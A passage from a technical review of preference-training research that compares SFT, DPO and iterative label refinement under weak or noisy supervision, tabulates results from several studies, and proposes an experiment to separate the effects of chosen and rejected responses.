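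In most experiments, a small model played the role of an unreliable supervisor. It learned from correct solutions to half of the training problems, then wrote flawed example responses for the other half. A second copy of the small model learned to judge answers by preferring the correct solutions to outputs from partly trained versions of the model. These pairs were also labelled by source, so some of the rejected outputs may have been right. A larger model, either Mistral-7B or Llama 3 70B, then went through SFT on the flawed examples and several rounds of DPO, in which the small judge compared the larger model's own answers. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries and safe instruction-following.

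After SFT on examples from small models, the larger models outperformed those small models on every task. They still learned some of the errors, and did clearly worse than the same models after SFT on correct solutions.

Ye and colleagues found that DPO on a judge's verdicts brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the model worse. Using only the verdicts in which the judge was most confident helped somewhat. In one mathematics setting, accuracy after a round of DPO was 32% with all the verdicts and 36% with the most confident 15%. DPO did improve the model when they replaced the judge with a check against the correct answers, so the judge's comparisons were at least part of the problem.

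The results depended heavily on β, the strength of the KL penalty. With correct comparisons, a smaller β always worked better, because it let the policy move further from the errors it had learned during SFT. With the small judge, a small β made the model worse, and only a narrow range of larger values improved it. A large β reduces both the damage from wrong verdicts and the correction from right ones.

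Their alternative, iterative label refinement, repeats the following steps:

1. Split the example responses into two halves and train one model on each half by SFT.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not see, so that it can't repeat examples it has memorised.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing example, skipping pairs that are too similar.
4. Replace the example wherever the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident verdicts.
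5. Train a new model on the revised examples by SFT, starting again from the pretrained model.

The pairs in step 3 are the same kind that self-play uses, except that a judge decides which response is better.

Suppose 50% of the examples and 60% of the new answers are correct, independently of each other, and the judge is right in 70% of cases where exactly one of the two is correct. Without the 15% limit, the judge would replace wrong examples with correct answers in 21% of pairs and correct examples with wrong answers in 6%, raising the share of correct examples from 50% to 65%. Ye and colleagues state that the dataset improves as long as the judge is right more than half the time, but this holds only if the new answers are at least as accurate as the examples. If only 40% of the new answers were correct, the judge would have to be right more than 60% of the time to improve the dataset.

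A wrong preference label also does limited damage in SFT, where it only adds one poor example for the model to imitate. In DPO, the same label pushes the policy away from a good answer and may move it far from both responses.

Label refinement beat DPO in all four simulated settings, and the share of correct examples rose from round to round. The judge's comparisons were essential, since performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced examples with new answers without any comparison.

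An experiment with online workers confirmed the result. The workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example responses, and up to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds with Llama 3 70B, label refinement improved the model steadily. DPO improved it slowly with a large β, and quickly but only briefly with a small one. These results resembled the simulation with flawed examples and reliable comparisons, so under time pressure people evidently compared answers better than they wrote them.

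For more than 20% of the prompts in each round, the workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better. One worker had explained random forest, the machine learning method, as "a forest, usually in nature". Self-play labelling would have marked that answer as chosen over the model's correct one.

The study shows that when comparisons are poor, it is safer to use them to select texts for imitation. This doesn't mean comparisons teach nothing, since DPO worked when they were accurate, and label refinement uses them too. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, not RLHF with a separate reward model. Time pressure also may not cause the same mistakes as a task that people can't do.

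### When the chosen response is exactly what the user wrote

A good chosen response isn't sufficient either. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to write as a particular user would. They used the user's own text as the chosen response and a sample from the base model as the rejected one. Since the goal was to match the user's text, the chosen response was the best possible one and practically every label was right.

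All the models started from Llama-2-7B. One SFT baseline learned from all users' texts together, and another added a small set of weights for each user. DPO continued from the first baseline for five epochs with β = 1. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with the user's actual text.

| Task | SFT, shared | SFT, per user | DPO, user's text over model's | DPO, both from the model |
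|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 0.367 | 0.375 | 0.249 | 0.448 |
| Product reviews | 0.441 | 0.460 | 0.327 | 0.496 |
| News headlines | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.164 | 0.251 |
| Amazon book reviews | 0.308 | 0.339 | 0.332 | 0.383 |

DPO with the user's text as the chosen response scored well below both SFT baselines on the first three tasks. On book reviews, it beat both baselines on METEOR, another measure of overlap, but beat neither on ROUGE-L, which counts matching words that appear in the same order.

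The last column is the more telling comparison. Here the model wrote ten candidates, and Jin and colleagues picked a pair with a large difference in overlap with the user's text. The chosen response could be no closer to that text than the text itself, yet DPO now beat both SFT baselines on every task. The quality of the chosen response can't explain this reversal. (The method does have an advantage in the table, because it selected pairs by a version of the measure used to score the models.)

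Jin and colleagues derive an approximate rule in which the benefit of a pair grows with the difference between the two responses' scores. That rule implies that the user's own text should have been an ideal chosen response. But the derivation assumes that the model wrote both responses, and it didn't write the user's text.

The poor result probably has several causes. The starting model had already been trained on users' texts for five epochs, so it had little left to learn by imitation. Also, in every pair, the chosen response was written by a human and the rejected one by a machine. On book reviews, using other users' reviews as the rejected responses removed that difference and raised the DPO score from 0.332 to 0.360, which suggests that the model had partly learned to tell human from machine writing instead of learning the intended distinction.

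### Why weak pairs worked for delta learning

| Study | Starting model | Chosen over rejected | Wrong labels | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 3B model over 1.5B, about 265,000 prompts | About 20%, according to GPT-4o | Weak pairs match judged data |
| Pan and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Higher reward over lower, up to 41,633 prompts | None, according to the reward model | Chosen quality matters most |
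| He and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Higher score over lower, 30,000 pairs | None, according to the judge | High scores and moderate gaps work best |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B, after SFT on a teacher | Correct code over incorrect, 24,248 prompts | Almost none | Smaller models give better rejects |
| Ye and colleagues | 7B and 70B models after SFT on flawed examples | The model's own answers, ordered by a weak judge | Many, probably systematic | DPO adds little to SFT |
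| Jin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B after SFT on users' texts | User's text over model's text | Almost none | DPO mostly falls below SFT |

Geng, Pan, He and their colleagues all used the same starting model, so it can't explain their different conclusions. Those conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Pan and colleagues asked which pairs work best, whereas Geng and colleagues asked whether weak pairs work at all. The answers are compatible, since even training on pairs with the fourth-best response as chosen and the worst as rejected raised Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 25.8.

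In delta learning, the 3B model that wrote the chosen responses started ahead of the student on AlpacaEval 2, so imitation could account for some of the student's gain there. The gain on IFEval is harder to explain that way, because the 3B model was weaker than the student on that benchmark. IFEval was also the benchmark that improved under DPO but not under SFT in the UltraFeedback experiments by Pan and colleagues. The chosen response probably matters most for the style and fullness of open-ended answers, while the comparison matters more for following exact instructions. Two datasets are limited evidence for this, especially as Open Assistant 2 didn't show the same pattern.

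The number of pairs may also matter. Geng and colleagues had more than six times as many prompts as Pan and colleagues, and their weak pairs led to nearly the same AlpacaEval 2 score as Pan and colleagues' best pairs (36.1 against 36.5).

How the errors relate to the student explains the failures better than error rates alone. DPO failed for Jin and colleagues with almost no wrong labels but succeeded for Geng and colleagues with about 20% wrong. In the geometric account of delta learning, training does harm when the difference between the two teachers reinforces mistakes the student already makes. The students in the study by Ye and colleagues had learned from a small model's flawed examples, and a judge built from the same small model then compared their answers. The judge was likely to approve the errors the students had copied. Tülu had no such connection with the two Qwen models.

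### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

The most useful test would keep the chosen responses fixed and change only the rejected ones, including some that are better than the chosen ones. Pan, He and Cai and their colleagues always kept the rejected response worse than the chosen one, so they couldn't observe the effect of a reversed pair whose chosen response is good.

A developer could start from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and have independent judges select two sets of chosen responses, one slightly worse than the model's own responses and one clearly better. For each set, they would train three models with DPO and a fourth with SFT on the chosen responses alone. The rejected responses would be worse than the chosen ones for the first DPO model, equally good for the second and better for the third.

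If the gain comes from the comparison, worse rejected responses should improve the student even when the chosen responses come from the weaker set, and better rejected responses should harm it even when the chosen responses come from the stronger set. If the gain comes from the chosen response, changing the rejected responses should make little difference, and all four models in a set should perform similarly. A mixed result is quite possible, so the developer should report each skill separately.

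The chosen and rejected responses should come from the same mix of models and have similar lengths. Otherwise the student could learn to recognise the source, as probably happened with Tülu's own responses and with the users' texts. Each run also needs its own search for β, because a value that suits accurate labels can ruin a model trained on reversed labels.
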